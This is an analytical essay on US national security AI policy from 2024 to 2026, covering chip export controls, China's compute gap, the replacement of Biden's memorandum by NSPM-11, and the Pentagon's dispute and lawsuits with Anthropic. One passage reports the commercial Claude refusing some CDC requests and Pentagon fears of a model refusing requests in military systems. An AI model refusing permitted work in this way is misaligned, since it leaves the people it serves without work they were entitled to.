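Moolenaar and Sacks disagreed about what winning requires. Caps on chip exports to third countries make sense if the aim is to deprive China of computing power, because Chinese companies may smuggle chips out of those countries or rent them there. But the caps also drive customers towards Huawei, which undermines the aim of making the world depend on American technology. Biden's rule was meant to serve both aims. CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025) urged the new administration to aim for more than a simpler version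 of the rule, and warned that American success was far from certain.

Similar disagreements continued over sales to China itself. The administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with Biden's limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Moolenaar objected that China's military must not leap ahead "with U.S. hardware", according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). During the later argument over Nvidia's H200, CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make until at least 2028. Some leading hawks therefore found Biden's approach to exports, both to China and to third countries, closer to their own than Trump's.

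They also defended his testing office, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). On 23 May 2025, ten days after the rule's withdrawal, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Commerce to expand AISI's work. They described DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released that January, as a wake-up call. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025), they praised the office's technical expertise and ties with industry. They wanted it to test the best Chinese models, compare them with American ones, help companies prevent theft and prepare for surprises.

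Some of this became official policy within weeks, when Commerce renamed the office and told it to assess rivals' AI. The hawks' support probably helped the office survive, but it also changed the reason for having it. Their list covered Chinese models and Chinese theft, but not testing whether a new American model could help a terrorist.

### The view from China

Chinese commentators responded to the memorandum within a day. Li Baiyang, who teaches intelligence studies at Nanjing University, told the Global Times that Washington was "expanding the antenna of national security" into the AI industry. He thought this would disrupt international cooperation, and that the United States was writing AI rules to gain influence over other countries. An unnamed security expert in Beijing said countries already falling behind would face a hard choice, because the United States would refuse to work with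 any that broke its rules.

Li's description is largely accurate, although the newspaper is state-run and presumably chose critics it agreed with. Under the memorandum, intelligence officers help protect private companies, investment reviewers check whether deals involve trade secrets, and economists study the industry's competitive advantages, all for reasons of national security. Whether this is an abuse depends on whether the threat is real, and Li did not address American complaints of Chinese theft. Sam Howell of CNAS reported that several large chip companies had seen unprecedented attempts to steal their secrets after the US imposed export controls.

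The unnamed expert also accused Washington of hypocrisy for using AI in intelligence work while urging others not to misuse it, and cited Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. American civil-liberties groups shared some of that concern about surveillance but focused mainly on the memorandum's weak oversight.

Other analysts expected a race. They told the South China Morning Post that Beijing would invest more in AI and pursue self-reliance more urgently, according to Macao News' *Washington's national security memo on AI could intensify the tech war* (2024). In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a response could cancel the safety benefit of an American lead if it made the two sides more hostile.

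China was pursuing self-reliance long before October 2024 and continued afterwards. The USCC chapter traces the policy to a science programme of 2006 and to Made in China 2025, an industrial plan of 2015 with targets for domestically made products. In March 2023 China's cabinet declared that foreign "containment" made it necessary to speed up technological self-reliance. In the first half of 2024 China reportedly spent more on chipmaking equipment than the United States, South Korea and Taiwan together. The memorandum therefore at most confirmed what Chinese leaders already believed.

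The chip controls of October 2022 are a more likely cause of a spiral. Howell thought that China saw them as a direct threat to its security and used industrial espionage partly to reduce their effect. American officials then cited such theft as a reason for more protection. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI models. Moolenaar welcomed the memo in *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Each government could describe its latest measure as a response to the other's.

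Rhetoric also contributed to the cycle, though its effect is hard to measure. In *US report on China slammed*, Xu and Yang (2024) quoted experts in China's official press who said the commission's report made Washington look weak and defensive. A call for a new Manhattan Project probably alarmed Beijing more than the memorandum did, in which Biden avoided the word "China".

### The rivalry in late 2026

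Two years after the memorandum, the United States was far ahead in computing power but only modestly ahead in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, an American research group, used satellite images to study Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated that it had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They blamed American export controls for Huawei's weaker and less efficient chips.

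Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used as a standard for comparing AI chips. That implies well over a million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, which would still be about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, a year before Biden signed the memorandum, so this project was not a response to it either.

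Huawei plans to catch up by putting more computing power into each chip and linking far more chips together, and in September 2026 it presented a faster timetable. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still expected it to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and thought it unlikely to catch up by 2030. CFR estimated a much larger gap, calculating that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia. Smuggling would not close the gap, since Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei obtained ten times as much foreign high-speed memory as China's whole usable supply in 2028, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's.

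China's advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reported that China's enormous construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap. This supports Sullivan's warning about American power supplies. But China has so far lacked the chips to make full use of that electricity.

A comparison of data centres also leaves out the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), summarising a South China Morning Post report, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger. Biden's diffusion rule was meant to stop China from training advanced models on American chips in other countries. Its withdrawal may have made renting easier, although nobody can know how well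 the rule would have worked.

Rented chips help explain why Chinese models stayed so close to American ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, listed smuggled Nvidia chips and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers) as two other sources of help. In November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies acted against all three. Parekh described the American lead as growing from a range of three to six months to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gave nine months as the upper limit.

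Nine months is half the shortest lead that Scharre had assumed in 2024. If the Pentagon still took five years to adopt a new system, the Chinese army could take more than four years to adopt its equivalent and still have it first. The hawks' preferred measures had helped the United States build much larger computers than China, but the military value of that lead depended on how quickly American forces could use what the companies built.

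## AI companies as military suppliers

American forces could use AI companies' technology only if the companies agreed to sell it. Biden set out to make selling easier, and within two weeks of the memorandum OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all publicly offered more to defence and intelligence agencies. But he did not settle whether a supplier could forbid particular uses of its AI. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over that question in two courts, and Trump gave his own answer when he replaced the memorandum.

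### What Biden offered suppliers

Federal purchasing rules favour firms with experienced contracting staff, which a young AI company may lack even if its model is excellent. Biden gave the new working group on AI procurement until May 2025 to recommend changes that would speed up buying and let firms without such staff "meaningfully compete", in the words of the White House text. He also wanted agencies to prioritise technical quality when comparing offers and to require interoperability. If every model connects to an agency's software in the same way, the agency can replace one supplier without rebuilding everything else.

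The council that writes the purchasing rules only had to "consider" turning these recommendations into regulations. Biden also wanted the faster process to keep checks on safety risks and asked for objective measures of how safe and trustworthy the purchased systems were. These are forms of assurance testing, which fits Sullivan's argument that agencies adopt AI sooner when they trust it.

Companies also stood to gain protection from spies. Biden promised to warn them about threats and to provide "appropriate Government assistance" where necessary. This help could matter even to a firm that sold little to the Pentagon.

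### Three companies in the autumn of 2024

OpenAI published *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security* on the day Biden signed the memorandum. The paper supported his aim of keeping democracies ahead in AI and named translation, summarising documents and reducing civilian harm as suitable government work. The company kept its ban on using its models to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, but it had already dropped a broader ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. In December 2024 it agreed to help Anduril, an American weapons maker, improve defences against drones.

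On 4 November 2024, Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from the ban on military use in its licence for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download. Lockheed Martin and Palantir were among the first partners. Three days earlier, news had broken that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta could not have stopped them, because a company loses control of a model once others have downloaded it. The licence therefore mainly restrained users who feared a lawsuit or wanted Meta's goodwill.

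On 7 November Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that agencies could use Claude on Palantir's software in Amazon's secure cloud, which could hold information classified up to secret. Anthropic had changed its terms that June to let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. The company still banned its use for weapons design, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations.

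| Company | What it gained | Limits it kept |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A public case for more national security work | No harming people, destroying property or developing weapons |
| Meta | Use of its free model by American agencies and large contractors | The military ban for everyone outside the exception |
| Anthropic | A way into classified systems through established suppliers | No weapons design, domestic surveillance or malicious hacking, among others |

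The memorandum can't have caused all of this, because OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their terms months earlier, and a partnership between three companies takes longer than two weeks to arrange. But Biden gave the companies a respectable reason to announce such work, and OpenAI used it the same day. None of the three made its offer conditional on binding safety rules for the government.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

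By the end of 2025 Anthropic was an established military supplier. Federal judge Rita Lin set out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. It had cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon reached similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer.

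In talks that began in autumn 2025 about a new Pentagon platform, officials asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". By January 2026 the company had loosened its terms again to allow offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

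Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language for three months. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said no supplier would have a veto over the department, and he set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

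The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including work that had nothing to do with defence. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the same time. In a message to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater".

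Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

### The case for the Pentagon

Hegseth's central argument was that democratic control of the military means a supplier should not be able to forbid a lawful use of its product. He reasoned that voters elect a president, Congress passes laws, and officers answer to both, but nobody outside a company chooses its chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, agreed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that "operational uncertainty" arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

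Two incidents made officials worry that Anthropic's limits would interfere with real operations. Michael said that in December the company had offered to consider exceptions, but the Pentagon would have to phone for permission when it needed one. A commander under attack from a drone swarm might have less than a minute. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

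There was also a technical worry that Claude might refuse requests in a military system, which could cost lives. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and so influences which requests it will refuse. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners found a solution.

### The case for Anthropic

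Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. He also thought that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. If an agency lawfully bought the phone-location records of a million Americans, and an analyst needed ten minutes to study each person's movements, the work would take about 80 analysts a full year, so most of the records would go unread. An AI system might finish it in a day. The purchase would still be lawful, so a contract that permits every lawful use would allow this analysis, even though most people would lose the protection that slow human work had given them.

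Anthropic denied that it could interfere with operations. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The two bans were contract terms that no software enforced. Each new version also had to pass tests by the Pentagon and the cloud companies before it was used in operations. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

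Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted its claims. It had threatened to force Anthropic to provide its services, on the grounds that they were essential to national security, just before it declared the company a danger to national security. It kept negotiating with Anthropic afterwards, and by April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, the company's new cybersecurity model. Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation was dated 2 March, one working day after Hegseth had announced the decision.

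The Pentagon's worry about future versions is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier that trains its own models. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Anthropic's open refusal gave the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, but it is much weaker evidence that the company would sabotage what it had already sold.

Ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude, however, because other contractors had built it into their products. This is the best practical argument for a measure that reached beyond the contract, but it doesn't justify making a firm that supplied the army with boots stop using Claude in its accounts department.

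### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had made the designations under two separate laws, Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March. One law, section 3252 of the military code, concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly, and Congress assigned challenges under it to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

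Anthropic won early relief in California on 26 March, when Lin suspended the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. Contractors could again do business with Anthropic, but could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

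The final rulings also reached opposite results. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation under section 3252, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law covers "any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that motive is irrelevant. In response to the company's point about having no off switch, he said that the Pentagon cannot use AI that remains "trapped in amber" and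 will need new versions, and that Anthropic decides how to train them.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant hidden and hostile acts. On her reading, the word would not cover a supplier that states its restrictions openly and enforces them honestly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and being called a security threat.

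| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Designation in force in November 2026 | No | Yes |

The difference between the statutes explains most of the split, and Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But it does not explain why they disagreed about motive. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. Katsas's majority found that they acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because it favoured AI regulation. Trump's and Hegseth's posts attacked the company's politics, which supports Lin's account. However, the Pentagon had already been demanding the same term for months, as the majority's account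 would suggest.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In Lawfare, Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described different threats. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

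Much of the industry sided with Anthropic, including people who might have gained from its loss. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity. TechNet (2026) and three other trade associations also filed one. Retired officers, former service secretaries and 149 former judges supported the company too. Thayer's was the only outside brief on the appeals court's list that backed the Pentagon.

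Meanwhile, the Pentagon was replacing Claude. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the move was nearly complete. If Anthropic wins its case, it might therefore regain the right to compete for Pentagon work without getting back the work it lost. The company's relations with the rest of the government were less hostile, and Amodei signed Trump's safety accord at the White House four days after the company lost in the appeals court.

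### Trump's rules for suppliers

Without waiting for the courts, Trump told agencies in NSPM-11, on 5 June, to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or prevent its use. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can impose these restrictions through contract clauses "or other means".

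Requiring suppliers to get approval before changing a model is partly ordinary quality assurance. If a supplier makes an unannounced change to a model that sorts radar signals, the tests the army ran last month may no longer be valid. Even a well-intended update can introduce errors, so a cautious agency would want to approve it first. Neither of Anthropic's two bans conflicts with such a rule.

The words "prevent use of" are harder to interpret. If they refer only to a technical off switch, Claude Gov already complied, on the facts Lin found undisputed. If they also cover a legal right to object, almost any usage limit violates the policy. Nguyen and Horowitz described the directive in the broader sense, as requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*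 (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected agencies to turn the new policies into contract requirements. Companies may not know which interpretation applies until they see those contracts.

Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, even when they are only subcontractors. An agency may end a contract for convenience, normally paying for work already done, or for default, which treats the company as having broken its obligations and can make it liable for the extra cost of a replacement.

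Under Trump's waiver, an agency head may keep using such a company for up to a year, despite its restrictions, if national security requires it, and must report this to two White House advisers within 30 days. Biden's Framework also had one-year waivers, but they let agencies set aside the government's own safeguards to use a tool they needed.

In other respects Trump's offer to industry resembles Biden's. He ordered agencies to adopt the newest models from several suppliers more quickly, and offered willing companies help with vetting staff, securing data centres and stopping distillation. Yet the White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), accused the 2024 memorandum of having "fostered dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The memorandum's text doesn't support the charge, since Biden asked for a wide range of suppliers and for interoperable systems.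 But the complaint has some basis in what agencies did, because the Pentagon came to rely on Claude for classified work and needed more than six months to replace it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, demanded hearings on whether faster adoption would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Trump's directive forbids unlawful surveillance, but EPIC called its civil liberties promises "lip service". The prohibition also doesn't address Amodei's complaint, which was about surveillance that is still lawful.

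### Who sets the limits

The dispute weakens the safety-institution reading because it began while Biden's memorandum was still in force. A neutral body could have tested Amodei's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but Biden had kept AISI out of assurance testing for national security uses. The Framework deferred to Directive 3000.09 on weapons, and the Framework's surveillance bans did not cover everything that worried Anthropic. So only Anthropic's own terms as a supplier prohibited the two disputed uses outright.

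Those clauses had worked for more than a year because the Pentagon accepted them, and it gave Anthropic security clearance and new business during that time. Once Hegseth objected, the clauses could still keep Claude out of the disputed uses, but they could not stop the Pentagon from using another model for them. He told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If four companies can do a job and one refuses, that company loses its contract and the other three may still do the job.

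The courts could not fill the gap either, because Lin and Katsas had to decide how far the government may go in penalising a supplier that refuses, not whether AI should select human targets or search through Americans' data. A final victory for Anthropic would leave both of those questions open. The litigation still matters for safety, because a smaller supplier that knows it could also lose its other customers by refusing may never raise a concern, even about a fault that would endanger troops. Anthropic put its own losses in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

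Of the four, only Congress could bind every supplier and the Pentagon at once. The Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, which is close to one of Anthropic's two limits. If it became law, a contract for "any lawful use" would exclude weapons that nobody can stop, whichever company supplied the model.

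## The replacement of the memorandum in June 2026

The memorandum was in force for 589 days, and Trump was president for 501 of them. He revoked the 2023 order on his first day and could have withdrawn the memorandum by signing another document. After the 2024 election, the Institute for Law & AI gave some reasons why he might keep at least part of it. Presidents have traditionally kept much of their predecessors' national security policy, and some of the memorandum's positions seemed consistent with those of Trump's first administration.

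### Sixteen months under Trump

Trump's order of 23 January 2025 started a review of everything agencies had done under the 2023 order. Officials had to revise the budget office's memos on AI to fit the new policy and send the president an action plan within 180 days, FedScoop reported. Trump's order did not name the national security memorandum, but officials could have treated it as part of the review because subsection 4.8 of the 2023 order had called for it. The administration does not appear to have published any finding about the memorandum.

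For a time, agencies were unsure which work to continue. In both documents, Biden had relied on a National Science Foundation pilot programme that gave researchers access to computing power. When asked about the programme's future, the foundation said only that it was reviewing the new orders carefully. Americans for Responsible Innovation explained that a new administration usually pauses its predecessor's unfinished work but tends to leave finished products in place unless someone objects to them. The memorandum was finished, but 28 of its 30 dated tasks fell due after Biden left office. In the spring of 2025, the Just Security podcast *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* still counted the memorandum among the parts of Biden's AI policy that Trump had kept.

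The public record covers only a few of the tasks. AISI had tested its two models before Trump took office, and the intelligence agencies had written the Framework into their permanent rules. Trump's officials kept the testing office under a new name and the intelligence rules with small changes. They openly dropped AISI's duty to consider risks to privacy and other rights when it tested models. For most of the other tasks, outsiders cannot tell whether agencies finished them or let them lapse, because the progress reports went to the president and nobody had to publish them.

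Every task with a set deadline had come due by the time of the repeal, so Trump mainly cancelled standing rules: the Framework's nine bans, its safeguards for high-impact uses, the yearly count of waivers, and progress reports that would have continued until at least 2030.

He also rescinded the memorandum's "associated guidance" without listing it, which left it unclear which rules still applied. Suppose that in July 2026 an intelligence agency wanted to buy software that reads people's emotions from their faces. The Framework had banned this except for a lawful and justified reason, and the intelligence agencies' own directive required them to follow the Framework. The directive could be read as associated guidance that fell with the memorandum, or as a separate rule that stayed in force until the director of national intelligence changed it. Trump told agencies to update their policies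 only after new guidance came out, which supports the second reading but does not settle the question.

### The charge that Biden had slowed agencies down

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 accused Biden of having "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". Supporters of the competition reading made the opposite complaint, that Biden had hurried agencies into using AI.

The same fact sheet contains evidence against the charge. It lists the Pentagon's agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, announced in May 2026 while the memorandum was still in force. The Pentagon had also made agreements with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, after the Framework's safeguards took effect. Either the safeguards were light enough to allow all this, or officials were waiving or ignoring them, and nobody outside the government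 can tell which without figures on waivers.

Trump's officials could reply that agencies would have moved even faster without Biden's rules. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described a growing view in the White House that security agencies were adopting frontier AI too slowly. Paul Scharre had the same worry in 2024, but the delay he described came before the Framework took effect, so the Framework cannot have caused it. Small Wars Journal blamed secrecy rules and procurement bureaucracy for the slow adoption. It read Trump's order to close the "capability gap" between the public and national security staff as a tacit admission of the problem.

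Biden had also tried to speed up procurement. If one group thinks he rushed the agencies and another thinks he held them back, he may have struck a balance, or his memorandum may have had little effect on their speed.

### The two documents side by side

NSPM-11 is much shorter than the memorandum and deals almost entirely with the government's own use of AI. The table compares the public texts.

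| Subject | Memorandum and Framework, 2024 | NSPM-11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Quick adoption, with minimum safeguards for high-impact uses | The newest models for national security staff "without delay" |
| Testing commercial models for dangers to the public | AISI, the NSA and the Energy Department | None; the order of 2 June covers hacking ability |
| Testing the agencies' own systems | Fixed steps for high-impact uses, which an agency could waive | Testing of all AI that agencies adopt, by methods still to come |
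| Banned uses | Nine | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Civil liberties | Risk assessments, civil-liberties officers and yearly reports | Commanders and agency heads are responsible |
| International norms | A State Department strategy that also covered competitors | A strategy for sharing intelligence on foreign AI with allies |
| Theft of models | Better intelligence, warnings to companies and checks on investors | Joint security work with willing companies |

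The lists of addressees also show how the scope narrowed. Biden addressed his memorandum to the secretaries of commerce and health and the American ambassador to the United Nations, among others, while Trump addressed NSPM-11 to none of those three. NSPM-11 also omits the subjects they handle: civilian testing (the Commerce Department runs the testing office), biological risks, and international rules.

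NSPM-11 also leaves out several measures for building the American lead, including orders to bring in foreign specialists, speed up permits for data centres and list weak points in the chip supply chain. Trump had covered infrastructure in his AI Action Plan of July 2025, so its absence from NSPM-11 does not mean he had lost interest in it. But visas for AI specialists were among the competition measures that Biden had ordered most firmly, and NSPM-11 offers only better pay for specialists and special powers to hire them into government. NSPM-11 doesn't name China either, although Trump promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries.

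### Bans and civil liberties

Biden's bans covered specific uses of AI, such as inferring a person's religion from biometric data or making the final decision on someone's immigration status. Trump's ban on unlawful surveillance covers only surveillance that was already illegal.

The Framework did not protect an activist whom an agency tracked because of her speeches and one phone call abroad. It would have explicitly prohibited tracking her for her speeches alone. Under NSPM-11, the answer in both cases depends on existing law, so an official would have to work out what surveillance law and the Constitution allow.

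The two presidents also meant different things by bias. Biden's Framework required agencies to look for harmful bias in high-impact systems, while Trump forbade AI that would "embed ideological bias". For example, a face-recognition system might wrongly match 1% of light-skinned travellers and 4% of dark-skinned ones. Unbalanced training photographs can cause this gap without any political motive. The Framework would have required the agency to find and reduce the gap, but Trump's rule on ideology probably would not. A careful tester might still find it under Trump's separate requirement that AI be reliable.

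Small Wars Journal called Trump's prohibitions some of the clearest civil-liberties commitments in any American AI policy document, but pointed out that he had set up no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce them. The Framework's oversight was internal and also had weaknesses, but it named the officers who had to be consulted about a waiver and specified what they had to report.

### Foreign rules and stolen models

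Biden's third objective was a stable international framework for governing AI. He also wanted the United States to compete, but he treated foreign AI rules mainly as something for diplomats to shape. Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including foreign "governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. The State Department would then plan how to share the results with allies. The wording is broad enough to cover an ally's regulations if officials think they hurt American companies.

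Biden and Trump were closest on protecting models from theft, though Trump's offer to companies is more detailed than Biden's. Besides help with vetting staff and securing data centres, Trump proposed exercises in which government and company teams attack a system together to find its weaknesses, and security research that companies could not do alone. The NSA runs much of this through its AI Security Center.

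Small Wars Journal thought the plan would extend an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which cleared specialists help evaluate and strengthen commercial models. Breaking Defense noted that the NSA was also using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a use that Trump's waiver for suppliers would permit. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months earlier.

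### Four terms in place of "safety"

Biden put the word "safety" in the title of his memorandum. It does not appear anywhere in NSPM-11. Trump instead requires AI systems to have four qualities, which the White House text defines roughly as follows:

- **Reliability:** the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness:** it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including some that its designers did not intend.
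- **Steerability:** people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- **Controllability:** people can monitor its operation and results, and correct it when necessary.

Suppose the navy buys software to translate intercepted radio messages. The software is reliable if it consistently translates clear messages correctly. It is robust if it still works despite heavy static or an unfamiliar dialect. Its developers can steer it if they can make it favor accuracy over fluency. The crew can control it if they can see when it starts inventing words, and can correct it or switch it off.

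These are sensible requirements, but a model can meet all of them and still endanger the public. For example, a chatbot that can explain how to make a virus more infectious might give correct instructions every time, handle badly worded questions, pursue whatever goal its operator sets and stop when told to. Those qualities would make it more useful to a terrorist. Biden's definition of safety covered such a model because it included malicious use and harm to society, whereas Trump's four terms cover only how well the system serves the people who run it.

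His definition of "AI incident response" has the same limit, because it defines an incident as a loss of data or a fall in a system's performance, whether an attacker or a fault caused it. If a targeting system worked as designed and killed the wrong people, that would not count as an incident. None of the orders in the public text uses the term, though the classified annex may.

The testing in NSPM-11 is assurance testing of the AI that agencies adopt. The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had to propose standard methods for it. The White House also planned a test range for national security uses, if Congress paid for one. The joint exercises with companies would cover commercial models more widely, but their purpose is to protect them from attackers.

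Trump had addressed one danger to the public, hacking, in his order three days earlier. The NSA also has a central role in the testing under that order. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

The absence of the word "safety" makes the change look larger than it was in one respect. Biden's definition of safety also covered accidents and unintended behaviour, and steerability and controllability address some of these. Trump told agencies to prioritise research on these two qualities and two others. A scientist who studies how to stop an AI system from pursuing the wrong goal could therefore apply for funding for work that Biden would have called safety research.

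### Continuity, lost guardrails or new caution

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had praised Biden's balance in 2024, saw more continuity than change. In his part of the joint article with Nguyen, he advised readers to look past the White House's rhetoric. Trump made commanders responsible for the AI they use, within a chain of command that runs from voters through the president to the soldier. Horowitz said experts from both parties had argued for this for years, and that it was consistent with Biden's memorandum. He also thought the update of Directive 3000.09 made sense, because people had expected it and the technology was changing quickly.

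He doubted the officials who would carry out the policy. He wrote that the White House had spent 18 months showing that it believed executive power has no constraints, so a promise of accountability meant less from Trump than it might have from another president. He also asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

His view that the two documents are alike has some independent support. Americans for Responsible Innovation applauded Biden's memorandum in 2024 and welcomed Trump's replacement on the day it came out. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* emphasised the replacement's orders to update military AI policies and recruit more technical staff.

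EPIC disagreed with Horowitz most directly, and complained that Trump gave agencies little information on how to protect rights. It also objected that he referred to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". Constitutional rights and privacy protections apply to many noncitizens too, such as permanent residents. NSPM-11 cannot remove their rights, because it requires agencies to follow the law, but an official who bases a new privacy checklist on its wording may leave them out.

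In comparing the same two documents, Horowitz focused mainly on who is responsible, which Trump changed little, while EPIC focused on what an official must do before using a tool. The public text of NSPM-11 contains almost none of the Framework's steps for this. A commander who is responsible for a bad decision can be punished afterwards, but a required test might have prevented it. EPIC therefore has the stronger case on safeguards, at least until agencies receive new rules.

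### Nguyen on testing and Klare on caution

Vinh Nguyen, who had been the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thought the main change was who does the testing. Trump moved testing from a civilian standards body to the security agencies and made assurance a condition of contracts. Nguyen attributed this to the government's weak position as a large customer for a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. The government therefore uses contracts to influence the leading companies, buys from several at once and develops its own ways to check what they sell.

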